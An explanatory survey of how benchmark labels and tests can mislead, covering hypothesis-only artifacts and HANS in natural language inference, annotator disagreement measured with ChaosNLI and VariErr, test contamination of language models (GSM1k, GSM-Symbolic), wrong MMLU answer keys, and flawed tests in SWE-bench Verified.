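Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, so it could not judge whether they followed from the premises. It still scored 67.0% on SNLI and between 52% and 54% on MNLI's two test sets, whereas always giving the most common label would score about 35%.

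It could do this because the workers tended to write each kind of hypothesis in certain ways. Words such as "nobody", "no" and "never" were strong signs of contradiction, as was "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity. Entailed hypotheses often used general words such as "animal" and "outdoors". Neutral ones tended to be longer and to add a cause or purpose. The SNLI instructions may have encouraged this, since the neutral hypothesis in their example about the dogs was "Some puppies are running to catch a stick".

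A held-out split does not expose such a shortcut, because the same habits shaped the training and test items. Gururangan and colleagues therefore divided each test set into easy items, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. The best of three models that read both sentences scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MNLI the figures were 87.6% and 64.1%. These gaps probably overstate how much the models relied on clue words, because the hard items, like those selected by Guo's failure screens on ImageNet, will also include mislabelled and disputed pairs.

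*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) found much the same clue words in SNLI. Its training method gives less weight to items that a hypothesis-only model can answer, but this raised SNLI accuracy by only 0.2 points. The small gain is weak evidence of whether the method works, because the shortcut also gives right answers on SNLI's test items. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well when language models write the pairs instead of crowd workers.

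### HANS: pairs on which the shortcut fails

To find out whether a model uses a shortcut, researchers need items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built such a test, called HANS. They suspected that models assume a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. This is correct for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". It is wrong for the same hypothesis if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". In MNLI's training data, 2,158 pairs support the assumption and only 261 contradict it.

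HANS also covers two narrower versions of the shortcut. One is to assume that a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" seems to entail "The actor danced". The other is to assume that a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" seems to entail "The artist slept". For each of the three shortcuts, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it fails. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 30,000 in all.

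They then tested four models trained on MNLI. HANS asks only whether the hypothesis follows, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | MNLI test (%) | HANS, shortcut right (%) | Shared words, shortcut wrong (%) | Unbroken stretch, shortcut wrong (%) | Complete unit, shortcut wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention (ignores word order) | 72 | 97–100 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM (reads words in order) | 77 | 98–100 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
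| SPINN (uses a grammatical analysis) | 67 | 93–96 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT (trained first on a large body of text) | 84 | 95–99 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

Crowd workers found HANS harder than MNLI. Their accuracy on HANS was 76%, and it was about the same when the hypothesis followed from the premise (75%) as when it didn't (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%. The difficulty of the sentences therefore doesn't explain why the models' errors were almost all in one direction.

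McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to MNLI's training data. BERT now scored 100% on every part of HANS, to the nearest point, while its MNLI accuracy rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. MNLI accuracy was therefore almost the same for a model that failed most of the difficult pairs and one that solved them all. But BERT had not fully learned the underlying grammar. In further runs that left some templates out of the extra training data, it got 98% right on an omitted template with clauses after verbs such as "said", but 0% on passives.

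### Disagreement that more votes do not remove

SNLI and MNLI have five labels for each test pair and use the majority as the answer key. This makes sense if the dissenting votes are mistakes. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested that assumption on 496 pairs from five datasets. Raters moved a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true", and there were an average of 39 usable ratings per pair.

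If disagreement were only noise around one true answer, the ratings for a pair should form a single hump. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski held back ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest, a single bell curve and a mixture that could have several humps. They then checked which model better predicted the ten ratings. One hump was enough for most pairs. For 20% of pairs, however, the mixture had a second hump with more than a fifth of the weight, and extra humps generally improved the predictions. Some of these splits were over what a word means, such as whether swatting something has to be forceful.

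Readers might also disagree because they imagine different contexts for a short sentence. In a separate experiment, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed raters single words, whole sentences or full paragraphs, and the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Longer texts take more effort to read, which could account for some of the increase, but there was no sign that more context reduced disagreement.

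In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 votes for each of 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MNLI, plus 1,532 items from a related task. They chose SNLI and MNLI pairs on which only three of the original five labels agreed. The new majority differed from the stored label for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. In one pair, the premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The stored label is entailment, but 93 of the 100 new voters chose neutral.

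Nie and colleagues sorted the pairs by the entropy of their votes, which measures how evenly the votes are spread:

H = −Σ pₖ · ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of votes for label k, and H is zero when everyone agrees. Model accuracy fell from about 90% on the pairs with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least. Some of this fall is unavoidable, because when the votes split almost evenly, another hundred voters could easily produce a different majority.

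### How a model can appear to beat people

Nie and colleagues also asked a new group of 100 people to vote on 200 random items from each part of ChaosNLI. The table compares this group's majority answers with those of RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, which was trained on more than 900,000 pairs from SNLI and MNLI.

| | SNLI, stored labels (%) | SNLI, new majority (%) | MNLI, stored labels (%) | MNLI, new majority (%) |
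|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 74.9 | 78.7 | 67.4 | 63.5 |
| Majority of a fresh group | 77.5 | 94 | 66 | 86 |

The model scores 1.4 points higher than the people when MNLI's stored labels are the answer key, but more than 22 points lower when the new majority labels are used. The small lead is well within sampling error for 200 pairs. Even a tie would be misleading, because the model had learned from the dataset's labels and the people had not, an effect Bowman and Dahl warned about. The new key does favour people a little, because both groups of voters were recruited in the same way and had the same instructions.

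### Scoring a model against the votes

Besides a top answer, most classifiers give each label a probability, and a test can compare these probabilities, q, with the vote shares, p. Two common measures are the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the Brier score:

KL = Σ pₖ · ln(pₖ/qₖ)

Brier = Σ (qₖ − pₖ)²

Both are zero for a perfect match, and researchers average them over all the items. Suppose that 55% of voters choose entailment, 40% neutral and 5% contradiction, and that three models give the following probabilities:

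| Model | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Top answer | KL | Brier | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | Right | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Right | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | Wrong | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.86 |

A and B have the same top answer, so they get the same accuracy score. B does far worse on the other two measures because it gives almost no probability to a reading that 40% of people chose. C gets the item wrong by the usual standard, but its probabilities are much closer to the votes than B's. KL penalises a model more harshly for giving a popular label very little probability, since it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, while the Brier score can't exceed 2.

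A third measure, entropy correlation, compares the entropy of the votes with the entropy of the model's probabilities across all items. It is high when the model's probabilities are more spread out on items where people disagree more. The votes in the example have an entropy of 0.85, close to A's and C's but far from B's. Entropy doesn't depend on which label gets which probability, so a model that gave contradiction 55% and entailment 5% would have the same entropy as the votes. So entropy correlation needs to be read alongside KL or the Brier score.

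Nie and colleagues mainly used the Jensen–Shannon distance, a symmetrical measure related to KL that runs from 0 to 1. On MNLI, the votes of two groups of 100 people were 0.07 apart. Every model was more than 0.30 from the human votes, slightly further than a baseline that gives each label a probability of one third.

### Training on votes, and how many votes are enough

Researchers can also train a model on vote shares, known as soft labels, as Peterson and colleagues did with CIFAR-10 images. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, trained a small classifier on fixed numerical representations of the ChaosNLI sentences. Training on soft labels instead of majority labels raised accuracy from 51.8% to 55.3%, lowered KL from 0.367 to 0.319 and raised entropy correlation from 0.13 to 0.28.

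Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, retrained all of a stronger model that had already learned the task. KL divergence fell from 0.226 to 0.136 and the Brier score from 0.118 to 0.079, while entropy correlation rose from 0.49 to 0.64. Accuracy rose by less than a point, which could be chance, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed nearly all of the improvement.

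Kohli also tried label smoothing, which needs no extra votes. It takes the same amount of probability from the majority label on every item and spreads it over all the labels. This lowered KL to 0.175 at best, but entropy correlation stayed between 0.45 and 0.49. Because label smoothing treats every item as equally uncertain, it makes a model less overconfident but doesn't teach it which items people disagree on.

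Kohli trained on random subsets of the 100 votes per item to see how many were needed. The table shows how much of the improvement from using all 100 votes remained with fewer.

| Votes per training item | Share of the KL improvement (%) | Share of the entropy-correlation improvement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81 | 51 |
| 10 | 91 | 74 |
| 20 | 94 | 89 |
| 50 | 98 | 98 |

These figures apply to the training data, because Kohli tested against all 100 votes in each case. Having fewer votes per test item causes a different problem, because chance in who voted raises KL. With K labels and N votes per item, even a model that predicted the exact share of the population favouring each label would have an average KL of about (K − 1)/(2N). For three labels, this is 0.01 with 100 votes and 0.05 with 20. When Kohli trained on 80 of the votes and tested against the other 20, KL rose from 0.136 to 0.171,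 close to the expected rise of 0.04.

On average, this chance component adds the same amount to every model's KL. If a test has many items, a few votes per item are therefore enough to rank models by KL, but not to measure how close any model is to a perfect match. Ranking models by entropy correlation takes more votes. Kohli found that entropy calculated from three votes correlated at only 0.44 with entropy from all 100, compared with 0.85 for 20 votes.

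Models' uncertainty is a poor substitute for human votes. In *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025) used models' behaviour to calculate many measures of an item's difficulty, such as how unsure the models were about it and how late in training they learned it. No measure's correlation with human disagreement exceeded 0.44 on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI or 0.26 on the MNLI part.

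### Scores of language models

*Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six Llama and Mistral models without further training on the task. On the MNLI part of ChaosNLI, the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, matched 64.0% of the stored labels and 69.7% of the new majority labels. RoBERTa-large had scored higher on the stored labels (67.4%) but lower on the new ones (63.5%), so which model ranks higher depends on the answer key. As with the supervised ImageNet models, one likely reason is that RoBERTa-large had learned its dataset's labelling habits. On the SNLI part, RoBERTa-large was more than ten points ahead with both keys.

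Madaan and colleagues also examined 40 of the large Llama model's apparent errors on MNLI and found some room for interpretation in all of them. Larger models gave probabilities closer to the human votes, but none came as close as a second group of people. These scores are out of date, since current models are much stronger. The disputed labels would still limit any newer model's accuracy, because the majority vote of a fresh group of 100 people matched only 86% of the new MNLI key.

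### Separating ambiguity from carelessness

In a vote share, a careless click counts as much as a considered judgement. Nie and colleagues tried to limit this by requiring workers to pass an entry test, which about 40% failed. They also mixed in pairs on which nearly everyone agrees and removed workers who often got those wrong. The remaining workers were right on about 92% of these pairs, so perhaps eight votes in a hundred would be slips even on an unambiguous item. In the 55/40/5 example, carelessness could account for all the votes for contradiction, but not for the 40% who chose neutral.

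Asking annotators for their reasons gives more direct evidence. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four trained annotators label 500 of the MNLI pairs in ChaosNLI and explain each label in a sentence. At least a month later, the annotators judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if none of the people who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

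In one pair, the premise is that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for a preprint, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose entailment, apparently after misreading the price, and all four later rejected that explanation. Two chose neutral because the premise gives no upper limit, and all four accepted this reason. The fourth annotator's label, contradiction, was harder to judge, because that annotator later withdrew it but two of the others found it reasonable.

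Counting each label once per pair, the annotators had given the 500 pairs 878 labels, and 129 of these (15%) were errors by this definition. That leaves 749 labels. Since a pair can have at most three, at least a quarter of the pairs have two or more labels that someone still defended. Under a stricter rule, which requires approval from at least two of the other three annotators, 642 labels remain, and at least 14% of the pairs have more than one. Annotators had already disagreed on these pairs, so the shares would be lower in MNLI as a whole.

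The annotators saw each other's explanations before judging their own, so they may have withdrawn some labels because others persuaded them rather than because they had made a mistake. Four people can also miss a reading that a hundred would find. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses VariErr's repeated judgements to estimate each item's difficulty separately from lasting differences between annotators. In medicine, ranked lists from experts can also provide evidence of which labels are plausible.

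VariErr also shows why benchmark builders can't clean up a set of votes by deleting the least popular labels. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels by how many of ChaosNLI's 100 voters had chosen them. Only 35 of the 100 least popular labels were errors, so deleting all 100 would also have removed 65 defended labels.

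## Questions for language models: leaked items and faulty answer keys

ImageNet's makers split its photographs into training and test sets, and most researchers kept to that split. Language models have no agreed split. Their developers train them on much of the public web, where a popular test circulates as a downloadable file, inside other datasets, in forum threads about individual questions and in worked solutions. Calling such a test "held-out" means only that the developer tried to keep it out of the training data. Outsiders usually can't check this, because few developers publish the data. They can still look for signs of contamination by writing new questions that closely resemble the old ones and comparing a model's scores on the two sets.

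### New problems to match GSM8K

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 word problems in grade-school arithmetic, 1,319 of them for testing. In one problem, James sends a 3-page letter to two friends twice a week, and the task is to work out how many pages he writes in a year. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built a new test to match GSM8K, as Recht and colleagues had done for ImageNet.

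Their writers, who had no help from language models, saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of steps and wrote new problems of about the same difficulty. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers kept a problem only if the two answers agreed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The researchers selected 1,205 of these so that the answers were similar in magnitude to GSM8K's, and called the result GSM1k.

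GSM1k seems to match GSM8k well. People asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem from a group of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems or 4.1 GSM8k problems. Greater difficulty explained most of the drop on ImageNet-V2, but it is unlikely to explain a lower score on GSM1k.

In mid-2024, the worst-affected models scored about 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Chance can't explain a drop that large, since at 80% accuracy the difference between scores on two tests of this size has a margin of error of about 3 points. The Phi and Mistral models scored lower on GSM1k at almost every size, and so did many little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard. The leading models, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, did about as well on both tests.

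The models that lost the most accuracy also tended to assign higher probabilities to the text of GSM8K's test questions, as they would if they had been trained on those questions. The correlation is loose, accounting for about a third of the variation in rank (r² = 0.36).

The strongest models may have avoided a drop in accuracy because their developers filtered the data more carefully, or because they could solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even the affected models had learned more than a list of answers. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems.

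### The same problems with new names and numbers

Another way to test for memorisation is to alter the published questions. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers but the same steps. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 scored higher on the original 100 questions than the middle of their range of scores on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

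They also built GSM-NoOp, a version that adds a statement that shouldn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The benchmark's answer is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 questions (%) | New names and numbers (%) | With an extra statement (%) |
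|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 10.1 |
| Mathstral 7B | 80.0 | 74.0 | 20.4 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models can't reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data. The paper became a standard reference for that view, but later work has weakened both parts of its evidence.

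The drops in score when names and numbers are changed are less certain than they look. The original significance test treated each model's score on the 100 original questions as exact, although a score of 87% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.4 points. According to the paper's appendix, the results would not be significant under a test that allowed for this uncertainty. Some entries in the full results also look like copying mistakes, because five base models have exactly the same GSM-Symbolic score as their versions trained to follow instructions.

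Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the open models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. They gave each template its own baseline difficulty, so that 50 versions of one problem did not count as 50 independent problems. Scores changed significantly for only 8 of the 20 models. The new versions also contained somewhat larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. After adjusting for this, four of the eight changes were no longer significant.

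The worked examples in the prompt also affected the results. When Długosz and colleagues rewrote those examples in four other styles, five of the eight models no longer showed a significant drop in any of those styles. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B were the only models whose drop they could not explain without patterns learned in training.

This re-analysis does not rule out a drop in the other models, because with 100 templates a real loss of a few points can easily fail to reach significance. That so many models scored lower on the new versions is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to have numbers that were easy to work with, every model would score lower on the new versions without having memorised anything.

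The larger drop, from the extra statements, seems to come mostly from ambiguous questions. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where the original study was done, had not released GSM-NoOp, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new statements for 945 problems. On the full set, the drop was about as large as in the original paper. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the statements to be truly irrelevant. On those problems, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

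One rejected statement, that the same bags had held 8 kilograms each last season, left it unclear which weight to use. A statement about unpaid days off in an earlier month passed. GPT-4o lost over 30 points in the original study but almost nothing on the audited problems, so the better result comes from better questions and not just from newer models.

The audit relied on a language model to decide which statements were irrelevant, so it may have removed the statements that mislead language models, including some that wouldn't mislead a person. With Claude Opus as the auditor, about 36% of the statements remained instead of 12%, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. But with only 117 problems, a real drop of a few points could go unnoticed.

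Findings about language models often become outdated quickly. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes a November 2026 study in which Owen Queen and James Zou checked 50 widely cited findings on 20 models. Within 15 months of publication, most of the findings they tested no longer held or had become much weaker.

### Reworded test items in the training data

Developers usually check for contamination by looking for text shared with test items, such as 13 consecutive words or 50 characters. This finds copied questions but misses reworded ones. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for the semantic duplicates that such filters miss. They call a training item a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, however different the wording.

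They could do this because Olmo 3, an open language model, has public training data. They used 1% of its general training text and all the data from its later training stages, about 260 gigabytes in total. A program converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a language model then judged the closest matches to each test item.

They found semantic duplicates for every task in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems from the contest website CodeForces. The published filters they tried would together have removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and under 1% of those for MBPP. The duplicate rates for both coding tests partly reflect how common the tasks are. For example, one MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of code is likely to contain such a function.

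The search found no duplicates of MuSR, which asks questions about short stories such as murder mysteries, but it found word-for-word copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in one of the later training stages. Olmo's developers have since fixed this error.

To measure the effect of such duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues split each test in half and trained Olmo 3 further on copies or reworded versions of one half, with worked solutions from a stronger model. They then evaluated it on both halves and on a related test.

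| Test | Training items | Before (%) | Half used in training (%) | Other half (%) | Related test, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 → 27.7 |
| MuSR | Reworded | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3 → 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 → 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Reworded | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 → 49.2 |
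| MBPP | Reworded | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |

Exact copies of MBPP tasks produced ordinary memorisation, with a large gain on the copied half and almost none on the other half. In *Memory Dial* (2026), increasing the pressure on a model to memorise likewise raised its accuracy on items it had seen and left its accuracy on unseen items flat.

On MuSR, by contrast, both halves improved by more than 20 points, so training on 125 stories helped equally with the other 125. The first section corrects for overlap by scoring the uncopied items separately, but that would not help here because the score on those items also rose.

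Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the gain reaches new items from the same test but not related tests. The evidence that it reaches new items is good, at least for MuSR. The evidence that it doesn't reach related tests is much weaker because of the tests they had to use. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the detective stories they paired with MuSR, so a moderate gain in ability might not have shown up. They paired the logic puzzles with science questions, though the two have little in common. The best-matched pair was MBPP and HumanEval, which are both sets of Python exercises, and the reworded items raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points.

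In a further experiment, the researchers aimed for a realistic rate of duplicates. They estimated from the MBPP results that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of any given test item. They added reworded MuSR stories at that rate to 10,000 ordinary training examples and trained three models from the Olmo and Qwen families. After ten passes through the data, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained on clean data, even on MuSR items that had no duplicates in the training data.

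This rate of duplication is probably not realistic for MuSR, because it comes from everyday programming tasks and the search had found no MuSR duplicates. Every item in one half of the test had four duplicates, so MuSR-like stories made up 5% of the training examples. The result shows what would happen if a developer's data contained that much material resembling one test. For Olmo 3, part of the 11-point difference arose because the model trained on clean data got worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

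A model that improves on unseen MuSR stories has still generalised to new inputs from the same source. But if developers train their models on different amounts of such material, comparing the models' scores is unfair. Hardt's proposal of equal further training is meant to solve this problem.

### Wrong answers in the MMLU key

MMLU, one of the most widely used tests of language models, has four-option questions on academic subjects from economics to virology. One question is which option is a biotic (living) factor that could affect a population's growth. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) points out that the answer key gives the destruction of the ozone layer. The right answer is a sudden reduction in animals' food.

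Students collected MMLU's questions from free online sources. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) introduced MMLU-Redux, a version in which experts rechecked a sample of the questions. Some answers had been copied wrongly, for example as C when the source had B, and some questions had lost context they needed. Errors were especially common in virology, where they affected 57% of the questions checked. GSM8K also has errors, and a cleaned version, GSM8K-Platinum, now exists.

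Later benchmarks can inherit errors and add new ones. MMLU-Pro made many MMLU-style questions harder by using a language model to write extra wrong options, which raised the total number of options from four to ten. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found errors that this conversion introduced. In one question, the correct value was 209.1 metres, but the converted answer key gave 198.7. In a virology question, one of the new "wrong" options was also defensible. Both questions then ended up in JudgeBench, which tests how well models judge other models' answers.

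Item response theory, which the audit used, comes from the design of exams for people. A common version gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

On a sound question, *a* is positive, so more capable models are more likely to be right. If *a* is negative, more capable models do worse, and a wrong answer key is one obvious explanation. Reviewers can therefore use the method to find suspicious questions without reading the whole test.

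Liang Yue and Eric Vance, of the University of Colorado Boulder, used a simpler signal in a preprint of 1 December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They classed 69 questions as disputed, meaning that all twelve models gave the same answer and it differed from the key.

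The key was wrong in all 63 cases that could be settled, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 of them. MMLU-Redux had already found 34 of these errors, and the other 29 were new. One disputed question is about what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports an entertainment system made in China. According to the key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because GDP counts only what a country produces.

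Unanimous disagreement is therefore a very reliable sign of a wrong key, but it misses most wrong keys. The 5,406 questions included 85 whose keys MMLU-Redux had already corrected, and the twelve models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of those keys. If unanimous disagreement also catches about 40% of the errors in the questions that MMLU-Redux did not cover, the 29 new errors would imply about 70 in that group. Adding the known 85 gives roughly 160 wrong keys, or 3% of the questions. This estimate is rough because it assumes that errors are equally easy to detect in both groups and that MMLU-Redux missed none.

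A 3% error rate in the answer key matters little when models score 60%, but it can hide most of the difference between models that score above 90%. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 checked the answer keys of 612 medical exam questions without seeing other models' answers, and 125 of its objections held up on a second check. Removing those questions raised the scores of all twelve models in the study by two to three points. The ranking stayed the same, except that two models that had been tied no longer were.

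The same audit again shows that wrong keys are concentrated among the questions that models fail. On 94 of the questions that no model got right, at least eight models agreed on one answer that differed from the key. The auditor's objection to the key held up for 59 of these questions. Doctors have not yet confirmed these judgements, and a language model may share other models' mistakes.

### Corrected labels as a test for memorisation

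Errors in an answer key can also help show whether a model has memorised a test. If experts correct the key, a model that memorised the published answers should lose the points it got for repeating the wrong ones, while a model that works out the answers should gain points.

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) provides the data for such a test. The task is to decide what a word means in a given sentence, such as whether "bank" means the side of a river or a financial institution. The model picks from the senses listed in WordNet, which also supplied ImageNet's classes. The published labels had been on the web for years, and another team had already corrected them once, in 2022.

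For the new correction, a panel of models selected suspicious items, and three professional dictionary editors reviewed them independently. A fixed rule required two of the three to agree. The review changed 211 labels and removed 56 items that had no good answer. On the 211 relabelled items, GPT-5.5 gained 190 correct answers and lost 5.

The result shows that GPT-5.5 was not answering these items from a memorised key. At most 5 of its 211 answers fit that explanation, and some of those could be ordinary mistakes. By contrast, in the same comparison on scanned documents, LayoutLMv3 repeated most of the old labels that the auditors had corrected.

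The test is less informative about items whose labels did not change, because when the published label is right, a model that remembers it and a model that works it out give the same answer. The panel's choice of items also biases the result, because models are more likely to flag a label that differs from their own answer. If the models had memorised a wrong label, they would have given it as their answer, and the editors might never have seen it. MMLU has the same limitation. None of the twelve models was repeating the key on the 69 disputed questions, but some may have been repeating it on the 51 known errors where they did not all contradict the key.

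Models do repeat published errors in other settings. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) studied errors in European Union laws that the EU later corrected. The researchers wrote 59 questions whose answers differ between the uncorrected and corrected versions, and put them to five models without giving them the documents. The models gave neither version in more than half of the 295 answers. Of the 127 answers that did give one, 57 gave the uncorrected version.

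The two results are consistent because a model can work out the right answer to only one of the two kinds of question. A sentence usually contains enough information to tell which kind of bank it is about, so a model can reject a wrong label. A question about food packaging does not indicate whether the law requires a particular laboratory test, so the model has to remember the answer, and the uncorrected text may be more common in its training data. Corrected labels are therefore a good test for memorisation on reasoning questions, but on questions of arbitrary fact a model can fail because it learned from an outdated source.

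Wrong labels in training data also hurt performance. When Philippov and colleagues used leading language models to relabel an old training collection, three older systems trained on the new labels scored several points higher on tests whose labels had not changed. Correcting RVL-CDIP's training labels had a similar effect on results for documents from other sources.

Some of the remaining errors on the word-sense test may be unavoidable. The best model reaches 95.6% on the corrected labels, and the top three model families are too close to separate. On the hard items, the three editors agreed only moderately (0.537 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Merging WordNet's finest distinctions into broader senses raised both the editors' agreement and the models' accuracy.

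### Private tests and claims about reasoning

Critics of benchmarks argue that high scores are poor evidence of general reasoning because the training data contains the test items or similar ones. If leaked items were the main reason scores rise, models should take longer to reach top scores on private tests than on public ones. But a study of benchmark saturation presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 found that private benchmarks stopped separating the best models about as soon as public ones did.

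This agrees with the GSM1k results, in which the leading models did as well on unpublished problems as on published ones. Leaked test items probably explain little of the leading models' progress, although they can still distort comparisons among smaller models.

A private test offers less protection against training on similar material. If its questions resemble thousands of public exercises, training on those exercises can raise a model's score without a leak. To check whether a gain extends beyond one test, Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting the score on a second test from the same field, on which the model already scores well above chance. If only the first score rises, the model has probably learned that test's kind of question.

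They also consider the objection that this matters little in practice, because developers can add every common task to the training data. A model trained this way could be very useful for those tasks, but a buyer could not use its scores on them to predict how it will do on a task that no developer thought to include.

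## Programming tests that reject correct solutions

There are usually many correct ways to fix a program, so programming benchmarks run a model's code through tests instead of comparing it with one stored answer. The best-known benchmark of this kind is SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or request) that programmers have since resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code.

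The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. It writes a patch, which is a set of changes to that code. SWE-bench applies the patch and runs tests that the model has not seen. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once a patch resolves the issue. Others pass on the old code and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

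These hidden tests take the place of the label, and they can be wrong in two directions:

score = share of tasks with a correct patch − share with a correct patch that the tests reject + share with a wrong patch that the tests accept

The tests come from the project's own programmers, who wrote them to check one particular fix and not every fix that would have worked.

### One issue, many correct patches

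OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a program that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. Someone had filed an issue asking for the diagrams to include type hints, which are notes that record what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who added this wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name, although the issue does not mention it. If a patch draws the right diagrams using a function with another name, the tests crash before they check any diagrams.

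This issue has several defensible answers, and the tests accept only some of them. OpenAI calls such tests narrow, and calls tests wide when they check for behaviour that the task description leaves out. For example, the original patch for one task from SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three issues. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so a model that fixes only the described issue will fail.

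### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI had already tried to remove such tasks. In 2024 it had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three reviewers for each. The screening removed 68.3% of them, according to *Autonomous Code Review* (2026), and OpenAI published 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Verified then became the standard measure of progress in AI programming, until OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

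Before that decision, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Of all 138 tasks, 35.5% had narrow tests, 18.8% had wide tests and 5.1% had other problems.

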